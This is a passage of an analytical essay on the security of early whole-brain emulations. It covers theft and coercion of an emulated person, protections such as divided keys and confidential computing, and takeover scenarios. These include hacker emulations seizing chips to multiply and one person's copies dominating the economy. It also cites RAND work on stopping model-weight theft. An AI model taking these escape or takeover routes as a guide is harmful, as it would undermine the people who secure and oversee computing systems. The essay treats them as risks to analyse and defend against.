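A right not to be deleted would still let a company store Ana for centuries without running her. The right would have to include some running time to be worth much to her. Guaranteeing one day a year would cost $2.4 million per emulation at today's prices, or $24,000 with hardware 100 times cheaper. She would also need the right to move to another host, because a company that knows she can't leave can charge whatever it likes or decide what work she does. At first, very few companies would have enough connected chips to run her.

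## How could an emulation be stolen, altered or held captive, and what would protect it?

The company that runs Ana can also copy her, change her or lie to her about what is happening outside, and so can anyone who breaks into its machines. A thief who steals her state file and has enough hardware can run it, and is then holding captive a woman who remembers her husband and wants to go home. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, write that pirating this kind of software can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking.

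A thief who copies Ana's file leaves her where she was. She feels nothing, and Ben still talks to her every evening, so nobody reports her missing. Even if someone discovers the theft, nobody can undo it, because the thief may have made more copies and nobody can prove that none are left. Nor can anyone cancel or change Ana's stolen memories, as a bank would cancel stolen cards or a company would change stolen passwords.

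### What could happen to her

A stolen file does Ana no harm while it sits on a drive. Nobody knows how to read a memory directly from synapses, so a thief who wants her secrets has to run the file and question the emulation. Hanson expects most emulations to fear "mind-theft" because it could lead to torture, slavery, exposed secrets and lost investments. The investments are the scan and the training, which a thief gets without paying for them. If a sponsor still owed $4 billion for the scan, a thief could offer the same person's work for little more than the cost of the hardware. Bostrom and Shulman add that a group of copies who live off skills that only they have might lose their livelihood through a single act of piracy.

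Unauthorised running doesn't require a thief. A host with Ana's consent for one instance could quietly start another.

Anyone who can write to the machine's memory can change Ana, but changing her in a chosen way is much harder. Because memories share synapses, nobody would know which numbers to edit to make her forget a conversation or trust a stranger. Even in the later, richer world Hanson describes, people can make only a limited set of adjustments to emulations because they still understand brains poorly. Trial and error on copies might find a cruder change that made Ana more obedient, and she might not notice it, since she would be judging it with the altered mind. At today's prices, a thousand one-hour trials would cost $100 million, so this too is mainly a danger for later.

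Lying to Ana would be much easier. *Sims and Vulnerability* quotes the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza as saying that whoever runs a simulated world has "godlike powers" over a mind inside it. The host could tell Ana that a year had passed when it was a day, or show her an imitation of her husband, Ben. Nothing in her memory could prove to her that she was talking to the real Ben. She could ask him something only the two of them know, but a host with a second copy of her could already have got the answer from that copy. If Ben sent her a digital signature instead, she would have to check it on a machine which the host controls.

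Hanson expects emulations to agree to occasional tests in simulations they can't tell from reality. An emulation in an unusual situation would then suspect a test, which he thinks would make it especially loyal and reliable. That may be good for employers, but an emulation that had really been captured might also think it was being tested, and cooperate with its captors.

A questioner who repeatedly resets an emulation can extract secrets as well as consent. Suppose each hour of questioning has a 2% chance of getting a password out of Ana. If the questioner restores the same snapshot before each one-hour attempt, and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once and would cost $10 million. Real attempts on one person wouldn't be independent, but the questioner would remember what had nearly worked, while Ana would have no memory of the earlier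 attempts.

The host can also switch the machine off, or threaten to. Outsiders could make a similar threat by locking every copy of the emulation's file and demanding a ransom. An extra backup in another building makes this harder, but gives thieves another place to steal the file from. If each site has a 1% chance per year of losing the file and a 1% chance of leaking it, and the sites are independent, adding a second site cuts the yearly chance of losing every copy from 1% to 0.01% but raises the chance of a leak from 1% to about 2%.

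### Outsiders and insiders

No whole-brain emulation exists yet, so the nearest evidence comes from AI models. A model's abilities are stored in its weights, the numbers it learned in training, which are expensive to make and easy to copy, as an emulation would be. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts on how to keep weights from being stolen. The study identified 38 routes of attack and defined five levels of security, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the study. The study considered attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced states.

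RAND concluded that nobody could yet protect a model connected to the internet against the most capable attackers, and that developing the necessary measures might take about five years. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a newsletter article, describes a task force that is building prototypes for the fifth level. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk, guesses that most leading AI companies are finishing level two and moving towards level three, which is meant to stop organised criminals and disloyal staff. Companies don't publish their levels, but if this guess is about right, an emulation with the same protection would be reasonably safe from criminals but not from a determined state.

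Insiders can leak files they already have access to without breaking in. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best AI models of its time was permanently leaked, and cites news reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Both companies had already given their files to selected outside users. RAND's urgent recommendations include keeping all copies on a few closely watched systems, reducing the number of people with access, and giving users an interface that lets them use the model but not copy it.

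Such an interface would be enough for Ana's clients and relatives, who only need to talk to her. But the researchers studying her have to look at her synapses to find out whether the emulation works, so she would be most exposed in her first years, when research is her most likely job.

A thief also needs the program that runs the file, but keeping the program secret would not help for long. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the earlier RAND study from weights to know-how, and finds that know-how is much harder to contain because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Experts consulted for the 2026 study thought attacks through people were highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker. The rules for simulating a neuron are know-how of this kind, and scientists would probably publish many of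 them.

### Why the host is the hardest to guard against

Ana needs protection from her host, which owns the machine she runs on, but ordinary computer security is designed to help owners keep other people out. The host controls her electricity, memory, clock and everything she sees, and it keeps the records that an investigator would ask for. Ana's testimony is little use if the host can restore her to a snapshot from before the mistreatment.

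Much of what a dishonest host would do looks like maintenance. Chip failures alone force the host to restore Ana from a snapshot some 27 times a day. The host also has legitimate reasons to copy and move her file, so an inspector can infer little about its honesty from finding that someone copied the file.

*Sims and Vulnerability* uses a definition by the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis, under which one person is vulnerable to another if she lacks something she needs to flourish, she can get it only from him, and he is free to withhold it. An early emulation meets all three conditions more completely than almost any other adult. Sandberg, whom the paper quotes, suggests that emulations should own the hardware they run on, since it is in a sense their body. Almost no one could afford that hardware at today's prices, and an emulation that owned it would still depend on staff to keep it running.

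The paper objects that the people enforcing the protections Sandberg proposes would be no more trustworthy than the people who run the machines, and it argues for competition instead. Emulations would pay protection companies out of their wages and leave any that treated them badly. Rival companies would look for mistreated emulations because each one would be a possible customer.

This might work eventually, but not for the first emulations, which would earn less than they cost and have very few hosts to choose from. Moving also protects an emulation less than it protects a tenant. When Ana moves to a new host, the old one may keep a copy of her, which would remain under its control. She can demand that the old host delete the copy, but nobody can prove that it has.

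People who have their brains preserved have even less choice, because they can't know who will own the machines. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 22 people who work on preservation. The respondents thought that, of the ways to revive today's preserved patients, emulation was the most likely to be developed first. A patient can sign a contract with a preservation company, but the organisation that hosts the emulation may not exist yet.

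### How far does size protect an early emulation?

The best AI models take up terabytes, and RAND notes that their size makes theft easier to detect or prevent. An emulation's state file of 2 petabytes is about a thousand times larger and takes days to copy even on a very fast connection.

Thieves have claimed to steal that much data. In February 2026 a group posted samples of what it said were more than 10 petabytes from a state supercomputing centre in Tianjin, enough for five files the size of Ana's. The centre serves more than 6,000 clients, according to Yee, in *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers*. Ana's file is 87 times as big as the 23 terabytes of Chinese police data that someone offered for about $197,000 in 2022, which OCCRP's *Hacker Claims to be Selling Leaked Data of a Billion Chinese Citizens* (2022) called possibly the biggest data breach in history.

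Paganini (2026), in *The alleged breach of China's National Supercomputing Center*, reports that experts who looked at samples thought the attacker had got in fairly easily and removed the data quietly. Nobody has independently confirmed the theft. BGR's *China Just Allegedly Suffered The Biggest Hack In The Country's History* says experts found the samples genuine, while a post on arroznegro.club (2026) says several security researchers doubt the claim. Even genuine samples don't show that the thieves have all 10 petabytes. The case is a reason not to rely on a file's size to prevent theft, but it is weak evidence that anyone has moved a file as big as Ana's unnoticed.

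A host can make an emulation's file size a much better barrier to theft by limiting the bandwidth of its connection, which is one of RAND's longer-term proposals. Ana can work and hold video calls over 10 megabits a second. At that speed, a thief would need 51 years to copy out her file. If 1% of her synapses changed in a day, copying out just those changes would take five months. Her off-site backups would then have to travel by van on encrypted drives, and the limit would not stop an insider who can carry tapes out of the building.

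The thief would also need 50,000 connected chips to run the file. Few organisations have that many, and a cloud company would notice a customer who wanted to rent them. Each hidden instance would draw 56 megawatts. *Sims and Vulnerability* mentions monitoring energy use to find secret laboratories, and the same monitoring could reveal a host that was running two Anas while reporting one.

At first, the organisations able to run a stolen emulation would mostly be states and very large technology companies, and states are also the attackers that current security is least able to stop. The need for chips mainly keeps out criminals, whom a well-run company might have kept out anyway. The price of $100,000 an hour would not deter an attacker who needs only a few hours, such as a government that wants to learn what a rival's chief weapons designer knows.

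A thief could also keep the file until it becomes cheaper to run, since it costs little to store and doesn't degrade. If memory prices keep falling at their historical rate, someone who steals Ana's file today could run it for about $1,000 an hour in 15 years and about $10 an hour in 30. The 56-megawatt power requirement will probably have fallen by then as well. Better security in later years would protect only later snapshots, so the first emulations need stronger protection than one would expect from their running costs.

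### Five protections

The table gives a rough judgement of how well five protections would work if competent people built them. The costs are for one instance with all its synapses.

| Protection | Against outsiders | Against insiders | Against the host | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption in storage | Good for stolen drives | Good, if they lack the key | None if the host has the key | Very small |
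| Divided keys | Good for stored copies | Good, unless several collude | Good for stored copies only | Delay |
| Isolated machine | Good | Weak | None | Little contact with the outside |
| Hardware that proves what it is running | Good | Fairly good | Partial | Perhaps $5,000 an hour or more |
| Computing on encrypted data | Very good | Very good | Good for secrets | Hundreds of millions of dollars an hour |

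**Encryption in storage** makes the file unreadable to anyone without the key. Modern chips can encrypt and decrypt data almost as fast as they can read it from a drive. But the machine has to decrypt the data to run Ana, so this doesn't protect the running instance. Losing every copy of the key would also, in effect, delete her.

**Divided keys** split control of the key among several holders. In the standard method, the key is the value of a random polynomial at zero, and each holder's share is the value at one other point. If the polynomial is quadratic, any three shares determine it, but two reveal nothing about the key. A lawyer, a hospital, a court, the project and Ben could each have one share, and any three of them could authorise a new instance. Ana shouldn't memorise a share, since a thief's copy of her would know it too.

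Divided keys are impractical for the running instance, because chip failures would require three people to approve a restart 27 times a day. The machine therefore needs its own key for routine restarts, and the host could get that key because it has the machine. Divided keys are better suited to the archive.

**Isolated machines** have no connection to outside networks. RAND recommends completely isolated networks for the most sensitive work on AI models. Isolation would suit an emulation used only for research, but one that worked for clients would need them to visit, and so would Ben. Isolation also makes the host harder to check, because Ana can't report mistreatment if every message has to go through the host's staff. Regular visits by outside inspectors then become much more important.

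**Hardware that proves what it is running** is the most promising protection against the host. The chipmaker builds a secret key into each chip. When a program loads, the chip computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with that key. Ana's keyholders check the signature and release the key that decrypts her file only if the program is the one they approved. The chip keeps the data encrypted wherever the host's software could read it. This is a form of confidential computing, which RAND lists as the hardest of its urgent measures to carry out.

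On a single chip running a language model, the slowdown is usually a few percent. A 5% slowdown would add about $5,000 to the cost of Ana's subjective hour. The slowdown would probably be larger for an emulation, because tens of thousands of chips would have to encrypt the spikes they exchange in every step, but nobody has measured it.

The keyholders could also require the program to report every restart to an outside register. Twenty-seven restarts a day would be normal, but several hundred, or two machines starting from the same snapshot, would suggest that someone was resetting or copying her.

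But the signature proves only which program is running. It doesn't show that the Ben on Ana's screen is real, and the host can still turn off the power. Researchers with physical access to such chips, which the host always has, have repeatedly extracted secrets from them. Ana's keyholders would also have to trust the chipmaker, which knows or could know every chip's key.

*Pre-Investigation into Security Requirements for Future Brain Emulations* (2021), from the hobbyist newsletter Dragonsphere Report, suggests deriving the key from the tiny manufacturing differences that make each chip unique, so that a copied file won't run on any other chip. But if the chip were destroyed, the file would be unusable, so somebody would need to keep a backup under a different key, which a thief could target instead.

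**Computing on encrypted data** would let the host run Ana without being able to read her. With homomorphic encryption, a computer can add encrypted versions of 12 and 30 without learning either number, and a keyholder can decrypt the result to get 42. In principle, a computer could run a model of Ana's whole brain this way, and only the keyholders could understand what she said.

Running an emulation on encrypted data is too expensive for now. Commonly quoted slowdowns range from about a thousandfold to a millionfold, depending on the task. Encryption would also remove the saving from event-driven simulation, because a computer that can't detect which neurons have fired can't skip any synapses. The emulation would then need about 209,000 H100s, before counting the encryption slowdown or long-term plasticity. A thousandfold slowdown would raise that to 209 million H100s, ten times the world's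 AI computing power in May 2026, at $418 million an hour. Even a hundredfold slowdown would require as much AI computing power as the whole world had that month.

More chips might not be enough. Each calculation adds noise to the encrypted numbers, and the program has to clear it regularly with a slow procedure called bootstrapping. If every step needed one round of bootstrapping and a round took ten milliseconds, Ana would run at a hundredth of real time on any number of chips. Checking whether a neuron has reached its firing threshold is also awkward under encryption. A programmer quoted in the Dragonsphere Report had the same trouble with the simple on-off functions in artificial neural networks.

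Engineers are improving the method. *Cerium* (2025) and *TurboFHE* (2026) both spread encrypted runs of AI models over several graphics chips, and *Cerium* is meant for terabytes of data. An emulation has petabytes of data, and encryption makes that larger. The host could still stop Ana or restore an old encrypted snapshot, and whoever held the key would have much of the power the host had lost.

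For a world with many digital minds, Bostrom and Shulman suggest having an artificial mind inspect private machines and then forget everything but its verdict, much as Hanson's spurs audit private records. An inspector that was itself an early emulation would cost as much to run as Ana. Bostrom and Shulman also warn that wider use of encryption could make some abuses easier to hide, since a machine that keeps a host from reading Ana could also keep the police from reading a copy held by a kidnapper.

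### Where emulations would live and work

In Hanson's scenario, emulations can see where their brains are running and how secure the hardware is, much as people can look up their location on a phone. They also keep reliable records of their copying. Some don't mind who copies and runs them, but most do, and Hanson thinks they would have many ways to protect themselves.

Employers would often prefer to keep an emulation's hardware on their own premises, where they can guard their secrets and talk to the worker without delay. The worker then has to trust the employer not to copy it. Hanson expects "clans", his word for all the copies of one person, to help solve this problem. A clan could buy a share in the firm, and both would have reputations to protect. If the two trusted each other enough, the clan would let its members run at the firm.

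Early emulations have less reason to take the risk of moving. At one to five times human speed, Ana can meet colleagues thousands of kilometres away in virtual reality, so her hardware can stay in one guarded building while she works for firms in several countries. Only highly secret work would justify moving her to a firm's hardware, and the firm would then have all the power over her that a host has.

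Copies of one person also depend on each other's caution. A thief who steals the file of one of Ana's three instances gets everything all three knew before they split, including any old passwords, and can practise deceiving the stolen copy before trying to deceive the other two. If one instance wanted to save money by moving to a cheap host, the other two would have good reason to object. The copies would probably agree on acceptable hosts before making another copy.

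Hanson also expects mind-theft to cause great moral outrage and attract charity. A charity that found a stolen instance would have to rescue her carefully, because if the police cut the power, they would erase her memories since her last snapshot, including her evidence against the thief. The rescuers would need to save her state first and then find 50,000 chips to wake her on.

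## Would early emulations make the world less secure?

So far the danger has been to Ana. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, ask whether the technology could be catastrophic for everyone else, and whether any policy would make it safer. They reach four conclusions:

- Emulation is probably safer if it arrives sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual.
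- It may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. They call this prediction weaker than the other.
- Emulation is fairly safe if owners can enforce their rights to computing time. If computing time is easy to steal, emulation is more likely to destabilise relations between states.
- Publishing the methods and software makes emulation safer if hosts can secure their computers, and may make it more dangerous if they can't.

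All four rest on argument, since nobody can test them experimentally yet. But the hardware estimates above show how much each depends on when the first emulations arrive.

### Is sooner safer?

The number of emulations that can run in the first year depends on the price of hardware at the time. If only a handful are running, a government can deal with a faulty or criminal one before there are thousands more. If hardware has become cheaper at the historical rate for supercomputer memory, a dollar buys about 50 times as much now as in 2013, when Eckersley and Sandberg finished their paper.

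The table continues that trend. It assumes that an emulation needs the equivalent of 50,000 H100s and that the total value of the world's AI chips stays the same. The last two dates are Schons's optimistic date for a first human emulation and that date plus 20 years.

| Emulation first works in | Cost per hour | Emulations on all AI chips | On one percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $100,000 | 400 | 4 |
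| 2036 | $4,600 | 8,600 | 86 |
| 2048 | $120 | 340,000 | 3,400 |
| 2068 | 25 cents | 160 million | 1.6 million |

The 2068 row depends on a trend continuing for 42 more years, and the trend could easily stop, so the row only shows the direction. If scanning or neuroscience is the last requirement met, the claim holds up well, because every five years of delay makes the hardware overhang almost five times larger.

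If hardware is the last requirement to be met, there is no hardware overhang whether the first emulation runs in 2040 or 2090, so the date hardly matters. Faster progress in scanning wouldn't make the first emulation arrive sooner.

A surprisingly early success could also be a bad sign, because it might mean that emulations need much less hardware than expected. In Sandberg's 2014 model, emulation sometimes arrives early because a crude model of the brain is enough, and the largest overhangs occur when the brain is unexpectedly simple. Earlier emulation is safer for any given level of required detail, but nobody knows what that level is.

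The need for electricity would slow the spread of emulations in the compute-limited case. In most of Sandberg's scenarios, an emulation uses far more power than a brain, and in some it uses more than the whole world generates. If the neuroscience breakthrough came late, efficient chips would already exist, so power would be much less of a limit.

### Scanning people before anyone can run them

If scanning becomes cheap years before anyone can turn a scan into a working model, projects could scan hundreds of people in the meantime. Emulations of all of them could start running soon after the neuroscience succeeds, so the first emulations would not all be copies of one person. If scanning is the last technology to be ready, every instance in the first year may be a copy of the same person.

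Having a hundred scans ready in advance would be an advantage, but at $1 billion each they would cost $100 billion, and few sponsors would pay that before anyone could use the results. Storing chemically fixed brains would be much cheaper, but each one would still need scanning after the breakthrough. That might take a year, during which one person's copies could multiply while the other brains waited to be scanned.

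The second conclusion is also in tension with the first. Hardware gets cheaper while everyone waits for the neuroscience, so more people could be emulated, with more copies of each, and the change could be sudden. Thieves could also steal scans from a large collection years before the people scanned had any legal protection. I would put little weight on this conclusion, and Eckersley and Sandberg don't put much on it either.

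### Could emulations steal the hardware to multiply?

An emulation needs more hardware to run more copies of itself. If it has to rent chips, the number of copies can grow no faster than its income, and the chips' owners can refuse to rent to it. But if emulations can steal chips, copies of a skilled hacker could take over chips to run more copies, which would then take over more chips. According to *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a thread on a science-fiction forum, one of the scenarios in the 2014 paper is "The Attacker Always Wins".

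If each emulated hacker in such a gang steals *r* chips a day, each emulation needs *c* chips, and the owners recover a share *d* of the stolen chips each day, the gang grows at a daily rate of *r/c − d*.

Suppose each emulated hacker steals 500 chips a day and owners recover 2% of their stolen chips daily. An emulation needs 50,000 chips today, so theft would add 1% to the gang each day while recovery removed 2%, and the gang would shrink. In 2048, on the table's assumptions, an emulation would need hardware that costs as much as 58 H100s do now. A hacker who stole the same value of hardware each day could then start eight or nine new copies daily.

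The formula overestimates what a thief could do today, because it ignores where the chips are. Half a million hacked home computers with 8 gigabytes of free memory each could hold an emulation, and criminals have controlled networks of that size. But if a message between two homes takes 50 milliseconds, and the machines have to exchange spikes at least once per millisecond of brain time, the emulation can't run faster than a fiftieth of real time. If people switched their computers off once a day, the emulation would also lose about six machines every second, along with the parts of the brain stored on them.

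The thief therefore needs most of a large data centre. Its owner would soon notice that customers' work had stopped, and could cut the power. Governments, however, can seize a data centre by law or by force, and better computer security would not prevent that.

Stolen computing time matters very little for emulations that arrive soon but could matter a great deal for ones that arrive late. By 2068, if the trend lasted, the hardware for one emulation would cost no more than a good home computer, and a single hacked machine could run a copy.

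Long before the first human emulation runs, the use of AI will probably have revealed how easy computing time is to steal. AI systems can already find and exploit software flaws, and they need a tiny fraction of the hardware an emulation does. If chips are easy to take over, criminals using AI will have taken over many of them by then. A poster in the forum thread expects a highly competent AI to find it fairly easy to hack or enslave an emulation. Early emulations therefore seem more likely to be victims of this kind of theft than to commit it.

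### Should the methods be public?

Eckersley and Sandberg point to some arguments that hosts can secure their computers, and they tentatively recommend open scientific methods and open-source software. If they are right about security, the case for openness is good. Several countries and companies could build emulations at about the same time, so none would have a monopoly. Outsiders could look for flaws in the program, and an emulation's lawyer could find out what it could do to her client.

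If the computers can't be secured, the same openness helps attackers. They get a free program for running stolen state files, and a flaw they find in it exposes every host that uses it.

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected AI model from the most capable states, which counts against the optimistic view. AI has since made it easier to search for software flaws, which helps both developers and attackers. A developer can search first and repair the flaws it finds before releasing the program. But an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, and many organisations run old software for years without installing the repairs.

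An emulation's host is better placed than most to keep its systems secure. It has few sites to guard, and its core program repeatedly solves a fairly small set of equations, which makes it easier to check than most large programs. Much of the risk comes from the staff and from the operating system and network software around that program. The host would most likely be reasonably secure against criminals but poorly secured against states, which matches neither of the two cases in the paper.

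Under those conditions, a project could sensibly publish its software and keep its state files secret. Other states would probably get the software anyway, since know-how is hard to contain, while criminals couldn't afford the chips to run it. The case for publishing the software weakens as hardware gets cheaper.

Openness also removes the leader's head start. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon argues that a race encourages people to give up safety for speed. She imagines a project four years ahead of its rivals, as the United States was with the atomic bomb. If its emulations ran 1,000 times faster than people, they would have 4,000 subjective years to work out safety measures for AI.

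On the first machines, emulations would have much less time to work. At one to five times human speed, a four-year lead gives each emulation 4 to 20 subjective years of work. That is still useful, but it's a weak reason to let one project keep everything to itself, especially if outsiders can't tell whether it spends the time on safety.

### Could one person's copies take over?

Salamon warns that the copies of a single person could take over "whether by economic means or by hacking", and might then develop a more dangerous AI. A takeover by hacking depends on stolen hardware, so the danger comes mainly from emulations that arrive late.

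The economic route is slow too. At the table's 2048 price, an instance whose work is worth $200 an hour would earn a surplus of about $700,000 a year if it worked nonstop. The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year. To take in one percent of that, one person would need about 1.4 million copies, four times as many as all the world's AI chips could run. Wages would also fall long before she had that many. She could dominate a small profession this way, but not the world economy.

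A government could run emulations without making a profit. Shulman describes a state that staffs its army, police and bureaucracy with copies of one loyal emulation, resetting each copy before its views can drift. There might be enough copies to assign one to watch each of the other residents. A state could use these copies to defend a liberal constitution or to make a tyranny permanent.

Early hardware could not run nearly enough emulations to watch everyone. In 2048, all the AI chips in the world would provide one watcher for every 29 residents of a country of 10 million. Filling key posts with emulations would be much easier. One percent of the chips could run 3,400 copies of a loyal officer for about $3.6 billion a year, which many governments could afford. Rulers have always had to worry that the people who carry out their orders might refuse, and using these copies would reduce the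 number of people who could.

Hanson objected on Overcoming Bias that copies reset to one template innovate less. This is less convincing here than it was for the economy, because a dictator may not want new ideas from the police. A stronger objection is that identical officers share the same weaknesses. Anyone who finds a lie or a bribe that works on one can try it on the rest, and resetting them removes their memory of having been fooled. A ruler could also use AI for these posts at lower cost, so banning emulated officers would remove only part of the danger.

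Shulman also imagines a war in which an attacker destroys its enemy but loses 90% of its own population. He argues that ordinary people would regard that as a disaster, but that copies who don't mind being deleted might accept it because they could soon replace their losses on new hardware. This argument doesn't fit the early years, because the first emulations would run in a few data centres that each draw tens of megawatts and depend on chip factories abroad, so such a war would hurt them more than almost anyone.

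Copies could make some conflicts less likely. Two countries that distrust each other often can't agree on inspections, because inspectors might learn military secrets. Shulman suggests a joint team with one emulation from each side, running on software that both have checked. The team could look at everything but send out only short public messages, too short to hide secrets in code. The operators would then restore both inspectors to their earlier snapshots, erasing the secrets they had learned. A hundred hours of inspection would cost $20 million today, which is affordable for a treaty on nuclear weapons. The method would work only if neither side could tamper with the machine, so it depends on the same security as the rest of the argument.

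### Would the first people be the wrong people?

In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) compare choosing whom to upload first with deciding what sort of god to have. They consider it inevitable that an emulation would become superintelligent, partly because it would have a perfect memory and could do hours of human thinking in a fraction of a second. The first emulations would have neither advantage, because an accurate emulation forgets things as its donor did and the hardware allows a few times human speed at best.

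The choice of whom to emulate first still matters, because that person may have the most copies. Feygin and colleagues want a volunteer between 21 and 65 who has long been content with life, dislikes conflict, and cares more about other people's welfare than about power or tradition. They would exclude the project's staff and their relatives, who might feel pressure to agree. They also propose a long training period, modelled on astronaut selection, so that staff can get to know the candidates, who would also have time to withdraw.

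These rules are mostly sensible if people survive the scan. Feygin and colleagues seem to assume they will, since they worry that opponents might attack the donor afterwards. If the scan is fatal, there would be far fewer donors to choose from. A healthy 30-year-old who volunteered to die for the experiment would have trouble passing a test that excludes anyone who "deviates significantly from normal behavior patterns". The realistic candidates are people who are dying and people who arranged to have their brains preserved, and neither group is representative of humanity.

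The market's preference for people who don't mind being deleted could make this worse, because someone unconcerned about their own survival might also be careless with other people's. On the other hand, a dislike of conflict would make an emulation less dangerous on its own but easier for a bad owner to use.

Shulman's answer is to select candidates carefully and then test them, which is easier with emulations. A project can put copies of one candidate through staged emergencies and temptations, compare their behavior with the person's behavior in interviews before death, and refuse to make more copies if the results are bad. This is a better check than any employer has on new staff, though it raises all the consent problems described earlier. Emulating several different people would also help, if the project could afford it. An unrepresentative emulation could do little harm while only a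 few slow ones exist. The danger comes from copying the first one thousands of times because it is the only file available.

### Is the research itself dangerous?

Another objection is that the harm would come before any emulation exists. Researchers will first work out how one type of neuron behaves, then how its synapses change with learning, then how a small piece of cortex works. AI developers could take any of these partial results, scale them up and train them on other tasks. The resulting AI might be very capable, but it wouldn't have any particular person's values. On this view, emulation research does harm at every stage until the last, and most projects will stall before they reach it.

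Filling gaps with machine learning would add to the problem. If a team doesn't know how synapses change over hours, it can train a neural network to supply the missing rules. The resulting emulation may behave like the donor for half a minute, then diverge as the artificial rules come to dominate its behaviour. It is also much easier to train an emulation to behave usefully than to train it to act as a human would and for the same reasons.

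An emulation without long-term plasticity might avoid the danger of revealing how brains learn, but it would be less useful than existing language models, so the project still wouldn't be worthwhile.

Salamon accepts that better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience would speed up both emulation and brain-like AI, and she is unsure which they would help more. She also says emulation isn't a stable end point, because emulated researchers could design AI faster than people can. But she thinks a good outcome is probably more likely if emulation comes first. Emulations would start with human values, unlike an AI designed from scratch, and people could prepare safety measures for them in advance. If emulations ran faster as computers improved, the AI programs they experimented with would never seem to them to speed up, which would make those programs easier to supervise. Early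 emulations would get little of this last benefit, because it requires very fast emulations.

The best reply to the objection is that AI developers have made rapid progress with very little help from recent neuroscience. A partial model of a mouse's brain would help them only if it offered something their own methods don't. Connectomes seem especially harmless, since they record a brain's wiring at one moment and don't show how the brain learned. Someone who takes the objection seriously could therefore support scanning but be more cautious about publishing learning rules. However, emulation still lacks those rules, so this policy would also keep emulation from working.

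The reply is weakest during a long international halt to AI development, which is also when emulation looks most attractive. With other routes closed, anyone who wanted to evade the halt would have good reason to study published brain research. A learning rule from a mouse's cortex might then be worth stealing, and governments would have to supervise emulation projects about as closely as AI laboratories.
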